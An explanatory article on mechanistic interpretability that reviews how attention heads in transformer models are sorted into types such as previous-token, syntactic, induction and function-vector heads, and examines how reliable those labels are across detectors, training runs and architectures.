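# Building reliable taxonomies of attention head types across models

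## What an attention head does and how one is given a type

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and heads are the only parts of the network that carry information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, and Llama-2-7B has 1,024.

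Researchers have noticed that some attention heads behave in recognisable ways, and they group these heads into named types. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it, while a retrieval head copies a fact out of a long document. A catalogue of types that applied to many models would save auditors a lot of work, because they could look for known types in a new model instead of studying each head from scratch. Whether such a catalogue is possible depends on how reliable the labels are.

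### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vectors it reads instead of replacing them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it predicts next.

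*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote. Heads in the same layer do not interact, and the output of the attention block is the sum of their contributions.

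### One head, written out

Let $X$ be the residual stream as a table with one row per token. (Most models rescale the rows before a head reads them, which the equations here leave out.) Three of the head's weight matrices turn each row into a query, a key and a value:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V$$

The head then compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

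$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query vector, often 64 or 128. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first receives about 79% of the attention and the other two split the rest. The resulting table $A$ is the attention pattern. To produce its output, the head averages the values according to the pattern and passes the result through a fourth matrix, which puts it back into the format of the residual stream:

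$$\text{output} = A\,V\,W_O = A\,X\,W_V W_O$$

The four matrices only matter in pairs. The attention scores are $QK^\top = X\,W_Q W_K^\top X^\top$, so the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_V W_O$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model built only of attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and the heads affect it only through the frozen patterns and the OV circuits.

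Sorting attention heads by attention pattern alone can put heads with opposite effects in one class. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences about two people. In one of them, Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", which the model continues with "Mary". At the last word, several heads attend strongly to "Mary". Some of them, the Name Movers, copy the name and raise its score, while two others, the Negative Name Movers, lower it. The researchers checked this by passing names directly through each head's OV circuit. For the Name Movers, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Negative Name Movers, the figure was 98% once the researchers flipped the sign of the circuit.

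### What can justify a label

A head type needs a criterion, which is the rule for what a head must do to qualify, and a detector, which is a concrete test with a score and a threshold. Detectors use the head's attention pattern, its weights, or how the model changes when a researcher intervenes on the head.

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect, since one pass over a text produces all of them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token by averaging, over each sentence, the weight that every token gave to the one just before it. A score of 0.9 means that, on average, 90% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. Trott treats this pattern as necessary but not sufficient for calling something a previous-token head, because it shows where the head reads but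 not what it writes or whether the model uses what it writes. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that works on tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one of them had a large effect on the output when removed.

The attention sink also distorts patterns. Each row of $A$ must sum to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and in most models it goes to the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found almost 80% of all attention on that token in a typical prompt to Llama 405B. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports measurements by Qiu and colleagues, who found an average of 46.7% in a 15-billion-parameter model and 83% in one of its layers.

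A head does almost nothing when it attends to the sink. In a Gemma 7B head that Barbero and colleagues examined, the value vector at the first token was the smallest, so the head added little to the residual stream when it attended there. The head attended sharply to the previous token if that token was an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. On a text with no apostrophes, a detector would classify it as a first-token head, along with every other head that was inactive on that text. Averaging over more text helps only if the text contains what activates the head. Barbero and colleagues measure sinks with a common metric from Gu and colleagues, the share of a model's heads that give the first token at least 0.3 of their attention on average.

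Classifying a head from its weights avoids having to choose a text. Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every token. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of this table to detect copying. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. They did not regard the measure as proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of a token when the head attends to it. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not of individual tokens.

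The more basic limit is that weights show only what a head would write if it attended to something. In all but the first layer, what it attends to depends on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream. The weights also don't show whether the model relies on what the head writes. In four models, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) picked out small components whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, then tested them on true/false questions. Some had no effect on the model's answer, and others pushed against it.

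### Interfering with a head

Ablation means removing a head's output and measuring how much worse the model does. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant, so they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe two more variants in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, which insert the output from one other prompt or from an input with added noise. They warn that zeros and noise can push a model into states it never reaches on real text.

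Even zeroing a head can be implemented incorrectly. Most implementations stack the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiply them by one large output matrix. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, when the matrix had already mixed the heads together. Huang ran the faulty and correct versions on GPT-2 small with a simple copying task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap.

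Even the correct version does not show that the top five heads are specific to copying. Removing them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads, so they matter for copying. But they also mattered for arithmetic, and a larger rerun gave no good evidence that the damage was specific to copying (p = 0.274). Huang therefore does not call them induction heads. The choice of score can also hide effects. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right before any heads were removed, so its accuracy could not have fallen.

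A small effect from ablating a head is harder to interpret than a large one, because models often compensate. GPT-2 small has Backup Name Movers, which copy the name only when a researcher removes the regular Name Movers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites an estimate that such backups make up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the ablated head looks much less important than it was. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backup components switch on in response to ablation. They weakened a signal in steps and measured the response of 81 downstream components. Of these, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it, as they already did in the undisturbed model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which makes the model appear to repair itself. If heads labelled as backups turn out to work this way, the label describes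 how they react to an experiment rather than what they normally do.

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the one it produced on a different prompt. If a patch from a sentence about Anna makes the model answer "Anna", the patched output carried the name. This is more informative than a drop in performance, which may only reflect disruption. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also points out that a patch can change the answer even where ablation does not, because other components preserve the information. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kind of prompt that produced them.

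Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that a head can pass several tests for a label and still not fit it. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads damaged answers to questions about clock times. Information about the task could be read from the activity of heads chosen this way, and restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. That head was still not a time-addition head, because the output it carried was general context. Moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, less than the 1.338 produced by a control patch with no change of operation. Quirke found no clean transfer in any head tested across three models, though the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the controls do not establish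 that the test would detect every kind of transferable state.

### Why "layer 5, head 3" is not a type

Papers refer to heads by address, which has no meaning outside the model it came from. An attention block's output is a sum over its heads, and the order of the terms doesn't matter, so swapping all four matrices of head 3 with those of head 7 in the same block leaves the model computing exactly the same function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the short proof. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights to produce heads that do the same job at the same address.

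In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head, they computed a feature of its attention that helps to detect made-up answers, then matched heads across the two models by layer and head number. The correlation between matched heads was 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the feature was near its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

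Raw weights don't reliably identify a head either. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and compensating in $W_K$ changes the numbers in both but not the QK circuit, though some position encodings restrict which matrices are allowed. The same is true of $W_V$, $W_O$ and the OV circuit. Li and Shen therefore match heads between two models by comparing whole QK and OV circuits, after rotating one model's residual stream to line up with the other's.

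Layers, unlike heads, have a fixed order, because each uses the output of the previous ones. But layer 5 is almost halfway up GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and near the bottom of GPT-3, which has 96. Layers can therefore be matched across models by relative depth at best, not by number.

In many newer models, heads are not fully separate units. These models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of key and value weights. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design to save memory, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as nearly universal in recent open models. With 32 query heads and 8 groups, heads 1 to 4 use the same keys and values, heads 5 to 8 use the next set, and so on. Each head keeps its own pattern and output weights, but moving a head into another group would change what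 it computes, and an experiment that alters a shared value vector affects four heads at once.

### Four questions about reliability

If addresses do not carry over between models, a claim that two models have the same type of head needs another basis. Trott lists five kinds of correspondence: function, position, when the heads appear in training, their relations to other components, and their place in the space of possible weights. Only function is strictly required. The functional label is then reliable if it still applies when something else changes, and there are four such changes to consider separately.

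- **Does the label survive new text?** A polysemantic head, one with several unrelated jobs, may pass a test on code and do something else on dialogue. Huang's ranking of heads was almost identical on two halves of the data (a correlation of 0.974), but both halves followed the same four-word template, so this was an easy version of the question.
- **Does it survive a different detector?** Two tests can claim to measure the same type and select different heads, as the two ways of zeroing a head did. When that happens, agreement between models on one of the tests is agreement about that test only.
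- **Does it survive a new seed?** The seed fixes the random choices in training. A refit, meaning the same design trained on the same data with another seed, should contain heads that meet the criterion, though not at the same addresses. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps throughout, but in the smallest model it settled in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.
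- **Does it survive a different architecture?** Here depth, head count and key sharing may all change together, often along with the training data. A failure is therefore hard to trace to one cause, and the detector itself may need rewriting before it can run on the new model at all.

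## The first head catalogues, for translation models and BERT

The earliest catalogues of head types date from 2019 and cover translation models and BERT. In a translation model, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. BERT is a Google model trained to fill in hidden words. Unlike heads in GPT-2, heads in BERT and in a translation encoder can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so these catalogues include next-token heads, which attend to the token after the current one.

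### Choosing heads by their relevance

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. They first estimated how much each head contributed to the translation. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the model's top-ranked next word and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. A head's relevance is its share of the total for its layer, averaged over many predictions. In every layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest.

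The researchers then looked at the attention patterns of the top-ranked heads and found three roles. Their catalogue would not have included a type that occurred only among low-ranked heads.

Each role had its own rule. A head counted as positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the token just before or after the current one.

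Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic if it beats a fixed guess by at least 10% at finding a grammatical relation. They ran a parser over held-out sentences and counted how often each head's largest attention weight linked, for example, a verb to its object. The fixed guess always picks the relative position where the related word most often appears. Without this baseline, a head that only attends to neighbouring words could be classed as syntactic, since related words in English are often adjacent.

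For verbs and their objects, the best head in the English–Russian model was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the baseline guess. In a model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the best head for linking an adjective to its noun scored 82% against 72%, which is just enough to pass. In a model trained on film and television subtitles, the best head scored almost the same, 81%, but failed because the baseline was 80%. The 10% threshold is also ambiguous. The best head for linking adverbs to verbs in the subtitles model scored 42% against 33%, which passes if the threshold means a tenth of the baseline and fails if it means ten percentage points.

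The rare-word role has no threshold. In all four models, the most relevant head in the first layer tended to attend to the least frequent words in the sentence. In the subtitles model, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words, it attended to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. Its attention was fairly spread out, unlike that of most highly relevant heads, so a search for sharp attention patterns would probably have missed it.

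### What was left after pruning

To find out whether the other heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The gates were random during training because a plain count of open gates provides no gradient for the training algorithm. Each gate still ended up almost fully open or fully closed. The researchers kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not take over the encoder heads' functions.

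BLEU scores translation quality out of 100 by overlap with human translations. On WMT, the full English–Russian model scored 29.6, and a model with only 10 of the 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 points of that. On subtitles, keeping only 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25 points. A subtitles model with 17 heads left still had heads performing every role in the catalogue.

This is good evidence that the roles are useful for translation, but weaker evidence about the heads that were originally labeled with them, because the heads kept learning during pruning. When few heads were left, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

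### BERT's heads, by average and by eye

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the attention patterns of all 144 heads. They used average weights to describe positional behaviour. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five did the same for the next token.

Much of the rest went to the separator, a token that BERT's input format puts at the end of each stretch of text. In layers 6 to 10, it received over half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. Small changes in that attention had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats these findings as early observations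 of the attention sink.

"What Does BERT Look At?" compared the best head for each grammatical relation with a baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed offset. One head linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for the baseline, and another linked objects to their verbs with 86.8%, against 40.0%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the baseline 70.2%. One of the 144 heads will always score highest, so a margin that small doesn't justify naming a head type.

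Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention patterns by their appearance. They labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). There were five classes:

- vertical, with stripes at the separator and other special tokens
- diagonal, with attention to neighbouring tokens
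- a mixture of vertical and diagonal
- block, with attention spread within one of two sentences
- heterogeneous, for everything else

The last class made up between 32% and 61% of patterns, depending on the task. Kovaleva and colleagues treated this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might track grammar or meaning. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects, the candidates they found were diagonal heads.

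They also disabled heads one at a time by making their attention uniform. Disabling some heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points. Disabling two heads that seemed to track who did what in a sentence made no difference to accuracy on any task. By contrast, Voita and colleagues had found that heads with recognisable roles were the last to be pruned.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) suggests that the two experiments measured different things, because Kovaleva and colleagues left the other heads unchanged, whereas Voita and colleagues let them adapt. After enough adaptation, the surviving heads may no longer correspond one-to-one to the originals. The kind of model may matter too. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) applied Kovaleva's classes to the heads that best survived pruning in BERT, and found a correlation of only 0.015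 between surviving and having a heterogeneous pattern.

### Two rules for the same role

Voita's and Clark's rules for a previous-token head can disagree in both directions, with each accepting a head that the other rejects. Two invented heads, each measured at ten tokens, illustrate this. Head B does not favour the previous token at four of the ten tokens, where it gives 0.94 of its attention to the separator and spreads the rest thinly.

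| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where the previous token gets the largest weight | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Weight on the previous token in those cases | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Weight on the previous token otherwise | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mean weight on the previous token | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Largest-weight rule (at least 90% of tokens) | passes | fails |
| Mean-weight rule (more than 0.5) | fails | passes |

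Head A's mean is (9 × 0.35 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.32. It favours the previous token at almost every position, but about two-thirds of its attention goes to other tokens. Head B is active only some of the time, and when it is, almost all of its attention goes to the previous token.

In the translation models, Voita's positional heads would have passed both rules. Their largest weight averaged more than 0.8 and fell on the favoured position at least 90% of the time, so that position received more than 0.7 on average. Heads like Head B are more likely to be a problem in BERT, where so much attention goes to the separator. Whether such a head passes also depends on how the detector treats special tokens. If the detector ignores the separator, the 0.02 that Head B gives to the previous token can be the largest weight left, and Head B then passes both rules.

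### A common test for every role

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that every paper used its own scores and thresholds, and that even a single paper could use different ones for different roles. They describe the 90% rule in two ways, once wrongly, as 90% of a head's attention falling near the current token, and once correctly, in terms of the largest weight. Both heads in the table would fail the wrong version.

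They also objected to averages. A head's score can vary widely from one input to the next, and a few extreme inputs can lift the average over a threshold. Their alternative uses the same procedure for every role:

1. For each token, list the tokens that a head with this role should attend to. Pande and colleagues call this list a sieve. For a local head it is everything within two positions, five tokens in all. For a syntactic head it is whatever a parser links to the token, for a delimiter head the special tokens, and for a block head the tokens of the same sentence.
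2. Divide the average attention per token in the sieve by the average attention per token in the whole input. A head that attends evenly to everything scores 1.
3. Do this for 1,000 inputs, which gives 1,000 scores for each head and role.
4. Take as the null hypothesis that the true mean score is 3 or less, and run a one-tailed test.
5. Assign the role if the p-value is below 0.05. Each role has a separate test, so a head can end up with several roles or none.

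Because attention weights sum to one, the score in step 2 simplifies to

$$\beta = \frac{m\,n}{|S|}$$

where $m$ is the share of attention that lands in the sieve, $n$ the length of the input and $|S|$ the size of the sieve. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the five nearest tokens of a 20-token input, it scores 0.6 × 20 / 5 = 2.4. The threshold of 3 is partly a judgement call. The mean over all scores was about 2.8, and Pande and colleagues rounded up.

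The formula also makes the test easier to pass on longer inputs. To score 3 as a local head, a head must put 75% of its attention on the sieve's tokens in a 20-token input, but only 12% in a 128-token input. A head that behaves the same way on short and long texts can therefore get a different label on each.

The significance test adds little to simply checking whether the average score is above 3. Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, and in nearly all the other cases both methods would have given the same answer. Because the test is about the mean, a head can still pass by scoring very high on some inputs and low on most. Showing that a head behaves consistently would require reporting how many inputs it passes on.

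Pande and colleagues applied the test to BERT after further training on four language tasks. On average, 73.43% of heads qualified as delimiter heads, and only 9.37% had no role. A mean of 70.9% of syntactic heads were also local, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% depending on the task. When they split the roles more finely into nine, one head in layer 7 had eight of them.

It is hard to tell how many of these heads really do two jobs. Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to grammatically related words tending to be close together. But their syntactic score compares a head's attention with evenly spread attention, whereas Voita and colleagues compared it with a guess based on position. A head that always attends to the next word can therefore be counted as syntactic for any relation that usually joins neighbouring words.

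### What later work kept

Recent papers still use the previous-token head as a category, though they tend to identify it by its mean attention weight on the previous token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) scores heads with the same average that Trott used. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the name for a head that gives most of its attention to the previous token on average, but finds that other heads in the same model also give that token a substantial share. Clark's practice of taking the best head for each grammatical relation is also still in use. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), for example, adapts it to models that read only from left to right.

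The evidence that models rely on syntactic heads is weaker. In 2021, Ryu and Lewis used Voita's rule to identify four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether the model relies on them. They took 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed, and forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, here "bed". On their scale, 1 means the model continues as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were. The intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

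They then did the same to random sets of four other heads. When the effect was measured on the paired words, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.32% of simulations, so the syntactic heads did not meet the researchers' 5% standard for being special. When it was measured on the whole vocabulary, the figure was 3.46%, which just meets the standard. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may also retrieve the subject in other ways, or that these heads mattered more earlier in training. They could not check the second idea because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

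## Induction heads: one name with several definitions

If "Mr Dursley" appears in a text and "Mr" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Mr" back to "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. Researchers write this pattern as [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. It applies to any tokens A and B, so the head can continue a sequence that did not appear in the training data.

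Elhage and colleagues named induction heads in 2021, after finding them in toy models with two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Researchers now use the name for heads in models of every size, but they usually assign it by testing a head's behaviour, without checking for the original mechanism.

### The mechanism in a two-layer model

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce the pattern:

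1. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer writes the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream. The vector at "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mr" came before.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the second "Mr" with this record at every earlier position. The record at "Dursley" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "Dursley".

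Let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$, $e(t_i)$ the embedding of the current token, and $p(t_{j-1})$ what the previous-token head wrote at position $j$. The part of the attention score that matters is then

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx e(t_i)\,W_Q W_K^\top\,p(t_{j-1})^\top$$

This is large when $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token. The token at position $j$ affects what the head copies but has almost no influence on where it attends. An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because no earlier head has written the record.

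This account is approximate even in toy models. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their own results, Redwood Research replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost when the head was ablated. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

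### A definition by behaviour

Olsson and colleagues conceded that the original definition of induction heads had been vague, since it described a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They also wanted to study models with feed-forward blocks, whose weights are much harder to analyse, so they redefined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens rule out heads that attend to earlier words merely because those words would make sense as the next one.

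The usual prefix-matching score, often just called the induction score, is an average of attention weights. For $T$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} A_{T+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{T+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the $i$-th token of the copy to the token that followed its original. Researchers often use 50 tokens, but four are enough to show the calculation. Take the sequence "lamp seven fish under lamp seven fish under" and two invented heads:

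| Current token, in the copy | Token that followed it last time | Weight from Head C | Weight from Head D |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | seven | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| seven | fish | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| fish | under | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| **Score (mean)** | | **0.70** | **0.04** |

Head C has a high score even though it is unreliable on "fish". Suppose Head D attends mostly to the earlier copy of the current token, for example from "lamp" to "lamp". It is then a duplicate-token head. It responds to the repetition, but it attends one position too early to copy the next token.

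Olsson and colleagues score copying separately. They report both scores for three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

They count all three as induction heads. The translation head, given the same passage in English, French and German, attends to the earlier word whose translation should come next. The pattern-matching head was tested on made-up lines such as "April fish", each followed by a number for its category. On problems like this, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category.

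Olsson and colleagues treat the scores as a continuum and give no cut-off in their definition. A detector that required 0.5 on both scores would exclude the translation head, but one that used only prefix matching, as most later detectors do, would rank it above the head that copies literally.

The standard test includes only one earlier copy of the text, so it also cannot show which copies a head would attend to if there were several. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) compares induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

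### Whether the behaviour implies the mechanism

The two definitions rest on different evidence. Researchers have traced the two-head mechanism through the weights of toy models, but they label heads in large models by their behaviour on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues say they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with feed-forward blocks. A paper that explains the two-head circuit and then counts induction heads in a 7-billion-parameter model has therefore not shown that those heads use the circuit.

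Models can also produce the behaviour in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "Mr" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there, without needing a previous-token head. The researchers also built models that could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes the comparison possible in a single layer. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, while ordinary one-layer models did not.

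Some evidence suggests that behaviour and mechanism are related. In small attention-only models, behavioural scores correlated well with measures taken from the weights. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all of which have feed-forward blocks. In every model, the weights of heads with the induction attention pattern read more strongly from earlier previous-token heads than the weights of other heads in the same layers did (p ≤ 0.0083). This makes the two-head mechanism more plausible in ordinary models, but a difference between groups does not establish how each labelled head works.

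### How widely the type recurs

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models and found heads that pass the behavioural test for induction in every standard model with more than one layer. These heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. But each model was trained only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the results allow comparisons between different sizes and designs, but not between repeated training runs of the same model.

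*Induction Mosaic*, a web page of heatmaps, covers about 40 open models, including several toy models trained for interpretability research. It scores each head by its average attention, on repeated random tokens, to the token after the previous copy of the current one. It does not measure copying, so it covers only half of the behavioural definition.

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models, but in their models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the layers. Looking for them at a fixed relative depth would therefore miss many.

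### Function-vector heads and in-context learning

Induction heads attract interest partly because of the claim that they account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They found that ablating induction heads removed nearly all of it in small attention-only models. They did not run ablations on their large models and describe the evidence there as correlational.

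Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. A function-vector head's output encodes the task shown in a prompt, such as translating a word. To score a head, the researchers average its output over prompts that contain ten examples of a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the averaged output. The score is how much the inserted output helps the model give the right answer.

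Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were typically in the same range for function-vector score. Ablating the top heads for one mechanism could therefore remove heads that also contributed to the other.

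The researchers tested this on 19 tasks, removing heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much harm as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still did substantial harm.

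This does not directly contradict the earlier ablations, because the two groups measured different abilities. When Yin and Steinhardt used the 50th-versus-500th-token measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in their models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as the models got larger. The experiment does undermine the inference from "this model has induction heads" to "these heads let it learn a task from examples".

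Some heads also changed type during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, roughly when Trott saw previous-token attention appear in the same model family. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

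They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to another function that replaces it, or that the head may keep doing induction while also performing other functions, which would make it polysemantic. They favour the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance. That result shows that a head can support these tasks without doing much induction, but not what happened to the heads whose induction scores declined. Either explanation would account for the decline, and in both cases a label given to a head early in training may be wrong by the end.

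### How many heads a detector finds

Taking the top 2% of heads fixes the number of induction heads in advance, at about three in GPT-2 small and 20 in Llama-2-7B, whatever their scores are. It also selects heads when a model may have none of that type. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in the smallest Pythia model and suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads, but the rule still selects one.

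Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use a rule that adapts to the scores. They rank a model's heads by induction score and draw a straight line between the first and last points of the resulting curve. The "elbow" is the rank at which the curve is farthest from that line, and they search for it only among the top 20% of heads. The number of heads to keep is

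$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\,K_{0.1}),\;K_{0.3}\big)$$

where $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3. Every head above 0.3 therefore qualifies, no head below 0.1 does, and the elbow decides about those in between.

For example, suppose 70 heads score above 0.1, 12 score above 0.3, and the elbow is at rank 60. The rule keeps 60 heads. If small changes in the scores move the elbow to rank 15, it keeps 15, even if the same heads are still above each threshold.

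Li and colleagues applied the rule to four models after further training on each of six datasets. GPT-2 small had 24 induction heads with five of the datasets and 26 with the other, about eight times as many as the 2% rule gives. Llama-2-7B had 15 after training on SQuAD and 61 after training on CoQA, although both are question-answering datasets. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the heads changed that much or the elbow moved.

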